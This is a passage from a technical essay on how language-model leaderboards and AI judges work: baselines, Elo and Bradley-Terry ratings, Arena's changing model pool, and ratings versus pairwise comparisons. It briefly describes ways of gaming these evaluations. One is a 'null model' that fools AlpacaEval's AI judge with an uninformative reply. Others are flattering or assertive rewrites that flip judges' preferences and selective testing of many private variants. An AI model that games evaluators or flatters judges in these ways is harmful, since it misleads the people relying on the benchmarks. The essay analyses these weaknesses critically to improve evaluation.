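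Both corrections can still be exploited. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that instructions about length could still move a model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues also cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. A simple version of their formula treated the resulting losses as an effect of length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%.

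In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a "null model", which gives the same uninformative reply to every instruction, could beat a fixed baseline. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* notes that such an entry tops the benchmark's leaderboard data. The reply must win by fooling the judge, so a better baseline alone would not stop it.

### Round robins and Swiss tournaments

The obvious alternative is a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the results into scores. Xu and colleagues checked the round-robin ranking of their 20 models and AlpacaEval's ranking against Chatbot Arena's. The table gives Kendall's correlation as a percentage and shows how many of the 190 model pairs are in the wrong order.

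| | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as fixed baseline | 63.2% (35 pairs) | 82.1% (17 pairs) |
| Round robin | 68.4% (30 pairs) | 86.3% (13 pairs) |

The round robin puts four or five more pairs in the right order, while length control puts 17 or 18 more in the right order. A developer who can make only one of these improvements should probably choose length control. The comparison favours length control, though, because the Chatbot Arena ranking used here had also been adjusted for style.

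Ten times as many comparisons is a lot for four pairs, so Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that needs fewer. It is modelled on the Swiss system in chess, where players face opponents with similar results. Models join the ranking one at a time. Each new model is first compared with a random opponent, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a provisional score. It is then repeatedly compared with the model nearest in score that it has not yet faced, and its score is updated after each match. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so a newcomer to a ranking of 64 models faces 6 of them instead of all 64. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin.

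This method avoids saturation for the same reason a mid-ranked baseline does, but it finds a suitable opponent for each model. A very strong new model is soon compared with other strong models, whereas a fixed mid-ranked baseline would lose to all of them on most prompts. Judges contradict themselves most when the two models are similar in strength, so balancing the order of the answers remains important.

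### When one baseline is the right choice

A fixed baseline is hard to improve on when the question is about that baseline. A company deciding whether to replace its current chatbot wants to know whether a candidate is better, and has little interest in how the losing candidates compare with each other. Researchers who modify a training method can compare the new model with one trained the old way. The baseline may also be human, as when a firm asks whether a model's reports are as good as its experts'. In such cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend the natural baseline, as long as nobody uses the results to rank the other models.

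When there is no natural baseline, one suggestion is to compare every pair of models if there are at most three. Three models form three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons than testing each one against an outside model. With four or more, developers often need only a few comparisons, such as a new method against the standard one and a cheaper version against both.

A full leaderboard may have too many pairs of models to compare them all. For that case, the researchers recommend choosing a baseline from the middle of the expected ranking, checking it with a small trial run, and publishing its informative share with the results. The middle depends on which models are competing. A leaderboard that covers only the strongest models should have a strong baseline, and a baseline that suits today's models will be too weak once models improve.

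Scores against a new baseline can't be compared directly with scores against the old one. GPT-4's score, for example, fell from 95.3% to 23.6% when the baseline changed. The formula behind length-controlled AlpacaEval can predict the win rate of any model on the leaderboard against any other, so developers could use it to convert old scores to a new baseline. They should check some of the predictions with direct comparisons, because the formula assumes that results against one opponent carry over to another, and the experiments with different baselines show that this is only approximately true.

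## What do Elo-style leaderboards measure when the pool of models keeps changing?

Users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) vote between pairs of models, so each model's baseline is the set of other models it has been compared with, rather than a fixed baseline that newer models could surpass. That set keeps changing as Arena adds models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models on 17 different days in October 2026. A model's rating can therefore change even when the model stays the same, and only some of these changes matter.

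### How votes become ratings

The ratings follow a formula that chess players have used for more than 60 years:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with about 174 Elo points to each unit of the score r. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, rising to about 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

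Chess federations update the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted chance of winning).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, and K sets how far a single game can move a rating. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32 and each beats the other once. After the first match, the winner has 1016 and the loser has 984. The formula gives the leader a 55% chance of winning the second match, so when it loses, its rating drops 17.5 points to 998.5 and the other model's rises to 1001.5. The model that won most recently is ahead, although both have one win and one loss.

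Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but less sense for a model that never changes. Arena found early on that its ratings varied a lot and began averaging them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tests a similar remedy on simulated matches, comparing ratings from a single ordering with the average over 100 orderings. Some of the simulated models are so close that the better one wins only 51% of the time.

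In December 2023 Arena switched to fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer affects the ratings. The fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It also assumes that models stay the same, but companies can update a model without notice, so Arena started to list dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152. Arena suggested three possible reasons: the voters or their prompts had changed, the March version had never faced the newest models, or people really did prefer it. To find out, Arena put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

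### Why a rating can fall when nothing gets worse

Like other Bradley-Terry scores, these ratings have no natural zero, so someone has to choose a reference point. One option is to keep the average at 1000. Suppose models A, B and C have ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, and a new model enters 100 points above A. The average rises to 1050, so re-centring subtracts 50 points from every model's rating.

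| Model | Before | After, with the average kept at 1000 | After, with C pinned at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | – | 1150 | 1200 |
| A | 1100 | 1050 | 1100 |
| B | 1000 | 950 | 1000 |
| C | 900 | 850 | 900 |

A still beats B 64% of the time, even though its rating fell from 1100 in spring to 1050 in autumn. Pinning one model's rating prevents readers from mistaking such a drop for a decline in the model.

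Arena's early code fixed the score of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, at 800. Later leaderboard data list Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at exactly 1114 with no uncertainty, so Arena presumably switched to fixing that model's score instead. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the step that puts scores in the range of chess ratings "purely cosmetic", but the choice of fixed score can mislead people who compare ratings from different sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1124 points in the example output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software for calculating the ratings, but it had about 1455 on the public leaderboard in 2025. Most of that difference probably comes from a different zero point.

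Pinning Mixtral's score fixes the scale's zero point, but a rating may still not mean the same thing every year. If voters grow to dislike the way 2023 models write, every newer model will gain on Mixtral at once. Few people now compare Mixtral directly with the leaders, so the gap between them depends on a chain of comparisons through other models.

Chess players have long debated whether a rating of 2700 is worth as much as it once was. When both players have the same K, the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. A junior who joins at 1200 and improves to 1800 therefore takes 600 points from opponents who have not got any worse, which pushes ratings down. But federations often give newcomers a larger K. If a newcomer with K = 40 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 10, the newcomer gains 20 points and the veteran loses 5, so the pool gains 15. Today's champion can't settle the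 debate by playing the champion of 1972 in his prime, but AI developers can stage that kind of match for as long as somebody keeps the old model, as Arena did with GPT-4.

### Uneven matchups and retired models

Because voters disagree about what makes a good answer, the best-fitting ratings depend on the mix of opponents, as they do for reward models.

Arena's mix is uneven because the company shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Since July 2025 it has corrected for this by weighting votes in inverse proportion to how often a matchup occurs. If a model has faced one rival 9,000 times and another 1,000 times, each vote from the rarer matchup counts nine times as much. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that scores therefore remain unbiased however the company samples the models. That is reasonable if "unbiased" means close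 to what even sampling would have given. But reweighting can't supply votes for pairs that never met, and it doesn't settle which models belong in the pool. It also widens the margins of error, because a few votes carry more weight.

Retiring models causes a subtler problem. Arena still counts the old votes on a retired model, but they all come from prompts written before it retired. If most users wanted casual conversation then and most later users want code, the model's rating is a poor measure of how well it would do on code, and reweighting its old votes can't change that.

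### Copies of the same opponent

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) points out another weakness of Elo ratings, which is that they depend on how many copies of an opponent are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all pairs meet equally often. All three have the same rating. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B's rating rises and A's falls, although A still beats B 90% of the time.

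| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Two copies of C | 928 | 1072 | 1000 |

B's rating rises because it now has two easy opponents, and A's falls because it has two hard ones. From these ratings, the formula gives B a 70% chance of beating A, but B wins only 10% of the time.

Copies can also distort ratings without a cycle, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) illustrates with three players in a clear order. For instance, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. With one copy of each, A's rating is 298 points above C's. With ten copies of B, the lead shrinks to 173 points, because the fit now depends mostly on matches against B. The order is still right, but the gap is much too small for A's 95% win rate against C.

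Real leaderboards contain many near-copies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks models on office work in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, where eight of the top 15 entries are four Anthropic models at two settings each. These entries can distort the ratings if they share particular strengths and weaknesses, which seems likely.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which is based on a game where two players each pick a model and the player with the better model wins. The method finds a mix of models that no single choice can beat on average, taking the most evenly spread mix if there are several. A model's score is its average result against that mix. In the cycle, A, B and C each get a third of the weight. If C has a copy, the two share C's third, and all the models still tie. When the researchers applied the method to Atari video games, human players tied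 with the best AI agents.

A drawback of Nash averaging is that when one model beats all the others, the mix consists of that model alone. Every rating then depends on results against the strongest model, and the weaker models nearly always lose to it. Earlier methods of this kind also work only for contests between two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a method that can include more players and whose ratings still don't change when copies of a model are added.

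Copied prompts are harder to handle than copied models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rating should ignore redundant prompts as well as redundant models, but acknowledges that this goes against the spirit of voting theory. If a thousand people want help with the same kind of email, there is a good case for counting all of them. Arena compromises by capping the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

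### The best of 27 variants

Companies can also influence a leaderboard by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies tested many private variants on Arena and could withdraw the ones that did badly. One company, named as Meta in the preprint, tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

Some of the advantage is luck. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. If 27 equally good variants each receive 1,000 votes, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. This excess shrinks after release because the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. After 9,000 more votes, it would average about 2 points.

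Arena made much the same argument in its reply. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because the simple formula above gives 14. It also noted that a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

But the variants may really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of 27 will typically be about 60 points above the average, and new votes will confirm its lead. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right as long as the model voters prefer is also the most useful one. But if a developer tries 27 personalities and keeps the most charming, its rating will rise without the model becoming more useful, and more votes won't reveal the problem. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that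 Arena ignored this incentive in its first reply, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about the companies.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that access to data was very unequal. It estimates that the top two providers received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Training on such data raised performance on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena, by up to 112% in relative terms, like a win rate rising from 20% to 42%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain with human voters. It also objected that an early count of open models had left out well-known ones such as Llama. The first objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that companies with more of the site's data can prepare better for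 its prompts.

Arena's current policy explicitly lets every company test several variants. If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. These rules are much better at correcting scores inflated by luck than scores inflated by a model's charm.

### Answers that suit the voters

One way to limit how much a leaderboard rewards style is to estimate how much of each rating comes from it. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) does this by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The method is much like AlpacaEval's length correction. The difference in length between two answers is divided by their total length, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), so 520 words against 500 counts as 0.02,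 but 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Length mattered far more than the other features. After controlling for style, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

The adjustment can remove too much, because some of the apparent effect of length is really an effect of quality. A worked solution to a maths problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better because of it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest randomised experiments. The adjustment can also remove too little, because its four features don't include flattery, jokes or emoji.

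When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the second-place score of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge for themselves, and many of that version's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji.

Voters evidently did like the experimental version's answers, so its success was not just luck. The example in LMArena's ranking software uses about 140,000 votes the company released in July 2025. Without style adjustment, the experimental version ranks ninth with 1067 points, give or take 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 57 points ahead, which means the experimental version should win about 42% of matches between the two. Arena now requires companies that publish a score before releasing a model to confirm in writing that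 the tested and released models are identical, and it removes the score if they differ.

The models that win more votes can also be the more accurate ones. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with checkable answers, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. AI judges compared pairs of answers without seeing the correct one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned their verdicts into rankings of 10 to 27 models. These rankings agreed well with rankings by accuracy, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79 on every benchmark. On four of the five, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

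Comparisons helped most when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, asking a weak judge whether each answer was correct produced a ranking with 38% of the maximum possible error, and comparing answers in pairs reduced this to 20%. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges had to rely on other cues. In those pairs, repetitive text could cut an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but it had no such effect when only one answer was right.

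This is good evidence that head-to-head judging can track accuracy on questions with definite answers. It is weaker evidence about Arena, where people are the judges, many prompts have no correct answer, and companies may tune their models to win votes.

### New kinds of votes in 2026

Arena itself sometimes changes what its ratings measure. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on May 12 it started counting those votes. According to the changelog, these battles tend to have longer, harder prompts with more code and more detailed instructions. A model that is good at code could therefore gain points without improving.

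Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, much as it does for style. The first bias would mostly cancel out if every model appeared on the left equally often, but the second would still favour companies whose models host more chats. Earlier turns seem to act as an extra comparison baseline, perhaps because a reply in a familiar style looks like a better continuation. Some users may value that continuity, in which case the correction removes a little real quality along with the bias.

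On June 4 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It uses behavioural signals, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. These signals don't depend on a rival answer, but they have also needed correcting. Steerability, for example, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake straight after a user's correction. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 15 would have outscored one that made two and fixed one, by 75% to 50%. On September 30 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts.

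### One set of tasks, scored in two ways

GDPval, a set of tasks from OpenAI, makes it possible to compare a changing pool of models with a fixed human baseline. The tasks come from 44 occupations and require real pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a research group, in the original scoring an expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and the model wins, ties or loses. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied about 71% of these comparisons.

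GDPval-AA uses 220 of the same tasks but compares models with each other. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges makes the comparisons, and the scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The table gives some results from late 2026. The last column assumes the usual 400-point formula applies.

| Model, at its highest setting | Rating | Predicted win rate against the pinned model |
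|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 ± 26 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 ± 25 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 | 79% |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 ± 24 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 ± 18 | 68% |

The first three models are too close to separate, but all are clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. A saturated human baseline would make such differences hard to see. If one model beats the professionals 90% of the time and another 95%, they look almost equal, but by the formula the second should win about 68% of direct comparisons between them.

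GDPval-AA's ratings don't show whether any of the models they rank does better work than a professional, because the ratings could be the same whether all the models were better or all were worse. They also can't show progress across versions of the test. In the first version, GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Today's leader has 438 points more, but the two scores aren't comparable because the first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and a different scale.

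A leaderboard can combine the two formats by entering the professionals' work as another competitor. The second version of GDPval-AA apparently did something like this, since systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes human work as the reference point for its scale. A model's lead over the human entry then gives an estimate of how often it would beat a professional, and comparisons between models can still distinguish the top models. The estimate is most trustworthy if judges regularly compare models with the human work directly, and least so if it is calculated only from other matches.

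## Do ratings avoid the problems of comparisons?

A rating here is a score that a judge gives to one answer on its own, say from 1 to 7. Elo-style ratings are different because they come from comparisons, so they can show that one model is well ahead of another without showing whether either is any good. If judges score each answer alone, developers don't have to choose a baseline to compare it with. But this method relies on all judges using the scale in the same way and continuing to do so, and much of the evidence suggests that judges don't.

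### What ratings offer and what they assume

A rating places an answer on a scale of quality. If a model averages 6 on emails and 3 on spreadsheets, its developer knows to work on spreadsheets first, even when the model wins 60% of comparisons on both. Raters can also give two equally good answers the same score. Ratings take little work to collect, because each answer needs only one.

Ratings can't form cycles either, because numbers can always be put in order. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare answers from a public dataset. In 8% to 11% of samples, the model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. When the models ranked three answers at a time, replacing the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of samples.

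These advantages depend on a score of 5 meaning the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge both think that A is better than B:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

If one lenient and three strict judges rate answer A, while three lenient judges and one strict judge rate answer B, A averages 3.75 and B averages 4.25, even though every judge would prefer A. If each judge compared the two answers directly, A would win every time, because a judge's leniency applies to both answers and cancels out.

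Having every judge rate both answers also solves this problem, but one judge can still outweigh the others when the ratings are averaged. Suppose two judges give A a 5 and B a 4, and a third gives A a 1 and B a 7. B has the higher average, although A would win two comparisons out of three. The average may be right if the third judge has much more at stake, like the students who needed the Pell Grant, but it is wrong if that judge just likes extreme numbers, and the ratings are the same in both cases.

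### Can statistics repair the scales?

A simple correction is to subtract each judge's average. This works for the lenient and strict judges, provided each has rated a similar mix of answers. But judges can differ in more complicated ways. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of a moderate reviewer whose scores of 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. It also quotes John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

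Wang and Shah prove that judges' scores can be useful beyond the order they give, although many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping. Take the two judges in the table, and let a coin decide which of them rates A and which rates B. Each judge sees only one answer, so neither can rank the two. If the lenient judge rates A, A leads by 6 to 2. If the strict judge rates A, B leads by 5 to 3. The wrong answer leads half the time, but by a smaller margin. For any two judges who would each score the better answer higher, if the wrong answer leads under one assignment, the right answer leads by more under the other.

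The researchers therefore choose the higher-scoring answer with a probability that grows with the gap:

P(choose the higher score) = (1 + gap / (1 + gap)) / 2.

This gives 90% for a gap of 4 and 83% for a gap of 2, so the rule chooses A 53% of the time overall. That is only three points better than a coin toss, but it shows that the numbers hold some information beyond their order, even when nobody knows how the judges use the scale. The guarantee requires random assignment, so it would not apply to a company that sends its hardest prompts to its strictest judges.

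### When comparing beats scoring

Two scores imply a comparison, so in principle scores should be at least as informative as comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh et al., 2014) tested this with seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers. Randomly chosen workers entered a number for each item, while the others saw pairs of items and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the entered numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

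| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
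| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Times are for the whole task. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster and more accurate on all seven tasks, but the advantage was smallest for taglines, which are probably the closest to chatbot answers.

People evidently don't compare two distances by first estimating each one in miles. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out more generally that converting scores into comparisons is harmless only if both kinds of judgment contain the same kind of error.

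A comparison still yields only one bit, so it has to be less noisy than a score to be worth more. For n ratings spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the best estimates is

d · σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one rating. Shah and colleagues prove that the error from comparisons depends on d and n in the same way, so which format is better depends on the noise and not on how much data there is. Their theorem is little help in finding the threshold, though. Its upper and lower limits for the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Their practical advice is more useful: try both formats on a few items with known answers.

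They also combined the judgments of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three. For distances, comparisons also had about half the squared error of ratings (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, ratings had a slightly smaller squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference is much smaller than the variation between repeats. The researchers rescaled all the estimates to run from −1 to 1, so the test doesn't measure the overall level, which is the main thing ratings are supposed to provide.

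Recent AI judges show a similar pattern. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had models predict people's emotional ratings of news items. A scale built from five models' comparisons matched the order of the human ratings on 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more pairs than direct scoring from 1 to 7. Comparisons by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash alone came within two points of the five-model scale. The result is more convincing because the human standard was itself a set of ratings.

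### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Judges may be easier to fool when they compare answers than when they rate them separately, even if comparisons are more accurate on average. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. They then told o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, use more elaborate language or be more flattering, without changing its facts or correcting its errors. Each kind of rewrite reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons, but only 9% to 10% of the preferences derived from separate ratings.

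A second experiment used 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of keywords, so a program could check whether two answers followed them equally well. When they did, the judges gave both answers the same rating 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing the answers directly, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. They tended to choose the more assertive, wordy or flattering answer.

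This weakness could affect leaderboards. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved much less in one based on ratings. Another model did the editing and may have changed more than the tone, so some of the answers may have really improved. But that can't explain why the same rewrites affected ratings so much less.

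### Steady because it is coarse

A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a preference and would always recognise a tie. Low flip rates and high tie rates are therefore good signs only if the ratings also reflect real differences in quality.

Suppose a judge privately puts A at 5.2 and B at 5.0, and a more assertive tone lifts B to 5.3. In a comparison, the judge's preference flips from A to B. If the judge has to give whole numbers, both answers get a 5 before and after, but a real improvement of 0.3 would be missed too. Tripathi and colleagues calculated weighted scores, but these can be fractions and would almost never tie exactly, so the ties presumably come from whole-number scores. If the flips were also counted from whole-number scores, rounding could account for much of the difference between 9% and 35%.

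The researchers partly answer this objection with another test, in which one answer followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. With plain wording, both comparisons and ratings usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions, while ratings hardly changed. So the ratings did reflect real faults. But a missing keyword is a clear fault that a simple program can find, so the test gives little evidence about whether ratings reflect slight differences in quality.

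Whole-number ratings lose information. An AI judge assigns a probability to every possible score but usually reports only the most likely one. If it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, both get a 7, even though their probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.2.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares a judge's likeliest score with the probability-weighted average of its possible scores, using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On a scale from 1 to 9, the likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Averages picked the better answer in about 70% of those ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. Across all settings,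 the average was more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 cases. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first often made averages less accurate, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score.

With averages, GPT-4o was correct about 88% of the time when it rated answers separately and 90.5% when it compared them. On the same benchmark, the three smaller judges did better with separate ratings. Remeli and Hardt found the opposite with a weak judge on factual questions, so a judge's strength alone doesn't determine which format works better.

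### The same answers, rated and compared

An older experiment shows how much ratings and comparisons can disagree. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons of answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Formats agree | 42% | 41% |
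| Tie in one format only | 49% | 45% |
| Formats pick opposite winners | 9% | 14% |

Ratings and comparisons disagree 58% of the time for the AI judge, GPT-3.5, and 59% of the time for people. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. Reversals are less common, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% of the time for people.

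The format may not explain all of this disagreement. If ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but had the same shares of wins and ties, they would still have agreed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 33% for people. The actual figures are only slightly higher, which suggests that the judgments were very noisy. People also disagreed with each other a good deal when they all made comparisons. All the answers came from one small model, and the pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in quality than the rest. Today's judges might well be more consistent.

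Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on comparisons from GPT-3.5 and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with answers from text-davinci-003, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The researchers correctly conclude that a model does better when it is evaluated in the format used to train it. But the comparison-trained model led by nearly six points when people compared answers and trailed by less than one when they rated them.

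*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, using both formats on the same works. They judged five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts covered each of three types of painting, producing 3,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and 45,900 comparisons. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

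There were 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of each. The coarse scale probably explains part of the advantage, since an expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades must leave many tied.

Comparisons alone could not show what counts as a 4, however. To supply this, the researchers took paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed and used them as fixed points. They then converted each painting's score from comparisons, q, to the five-point scale:

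final score = 1 + 4 · σ(a · q + b),

where σ is the logistic curve and a and b make the results fit the fixed points. If a is 1 and b is 0, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become 2.1, 3 and 3.9. Two different ways of calculating q gave nearly identical results with the fixed points, but with none the average gap between them grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points. A few reliable ratings were therefore enough to give thousands of comparisons a common scale.

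Reward models can also combine ratings and comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model on comparisons to predict a probability for each possible rating, and uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on some answers to set the absolute level of the ratings. The labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one point in either direction, so they are useful for setting that level rather than for improving rankings.

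### The hidden baseline in a rating

People who rate a single item still judge it against what they have heard or read before, as Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this effect with artificial voices. In an earlier test, listeners had rated 187 systems, including some natural speech, from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi had new listeners rate only the best half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of those systems.

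One system lost 1.28 points when listeners heard only the top 11 systems. In the original test, nobody had given any of those 11 a rating of 1, but many listeners did when they heard them without the worse systems. That system is an extreme case, and some systems chosen for their high scores will score lower in a second test by chance. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite a separate experiment in which three older systems each lost a full point when listeners heard them alongside modern ones.

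Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since high scores remained more common than low ones even among the best systems. The narrower tests also separated good systems better. Among the top 11, the original test found two statistically significant differences and the narrowest test found 25. A rating scale can therefore have the same trade-off as a fixed baseline, because including a wide range of quality helps anchor ratings to absolute quality but leaves less room on the scale to separate the best systems.

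People who train a learner also take its earlier behavior into account. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The workers gave feedback after every step, from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest.

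| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the passable route |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers praised the same step when it followed bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. The two groups that punished it did not differ significantly from each other, but both clearly differed from the group that praised it. Trainers who judged only change should have been neutral about a dog that was no better or worse than before, so these trainers seem to have expected progress.

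MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which subtracts the value V of the learner's usual behaviour from the value Q of an action a in situation s:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

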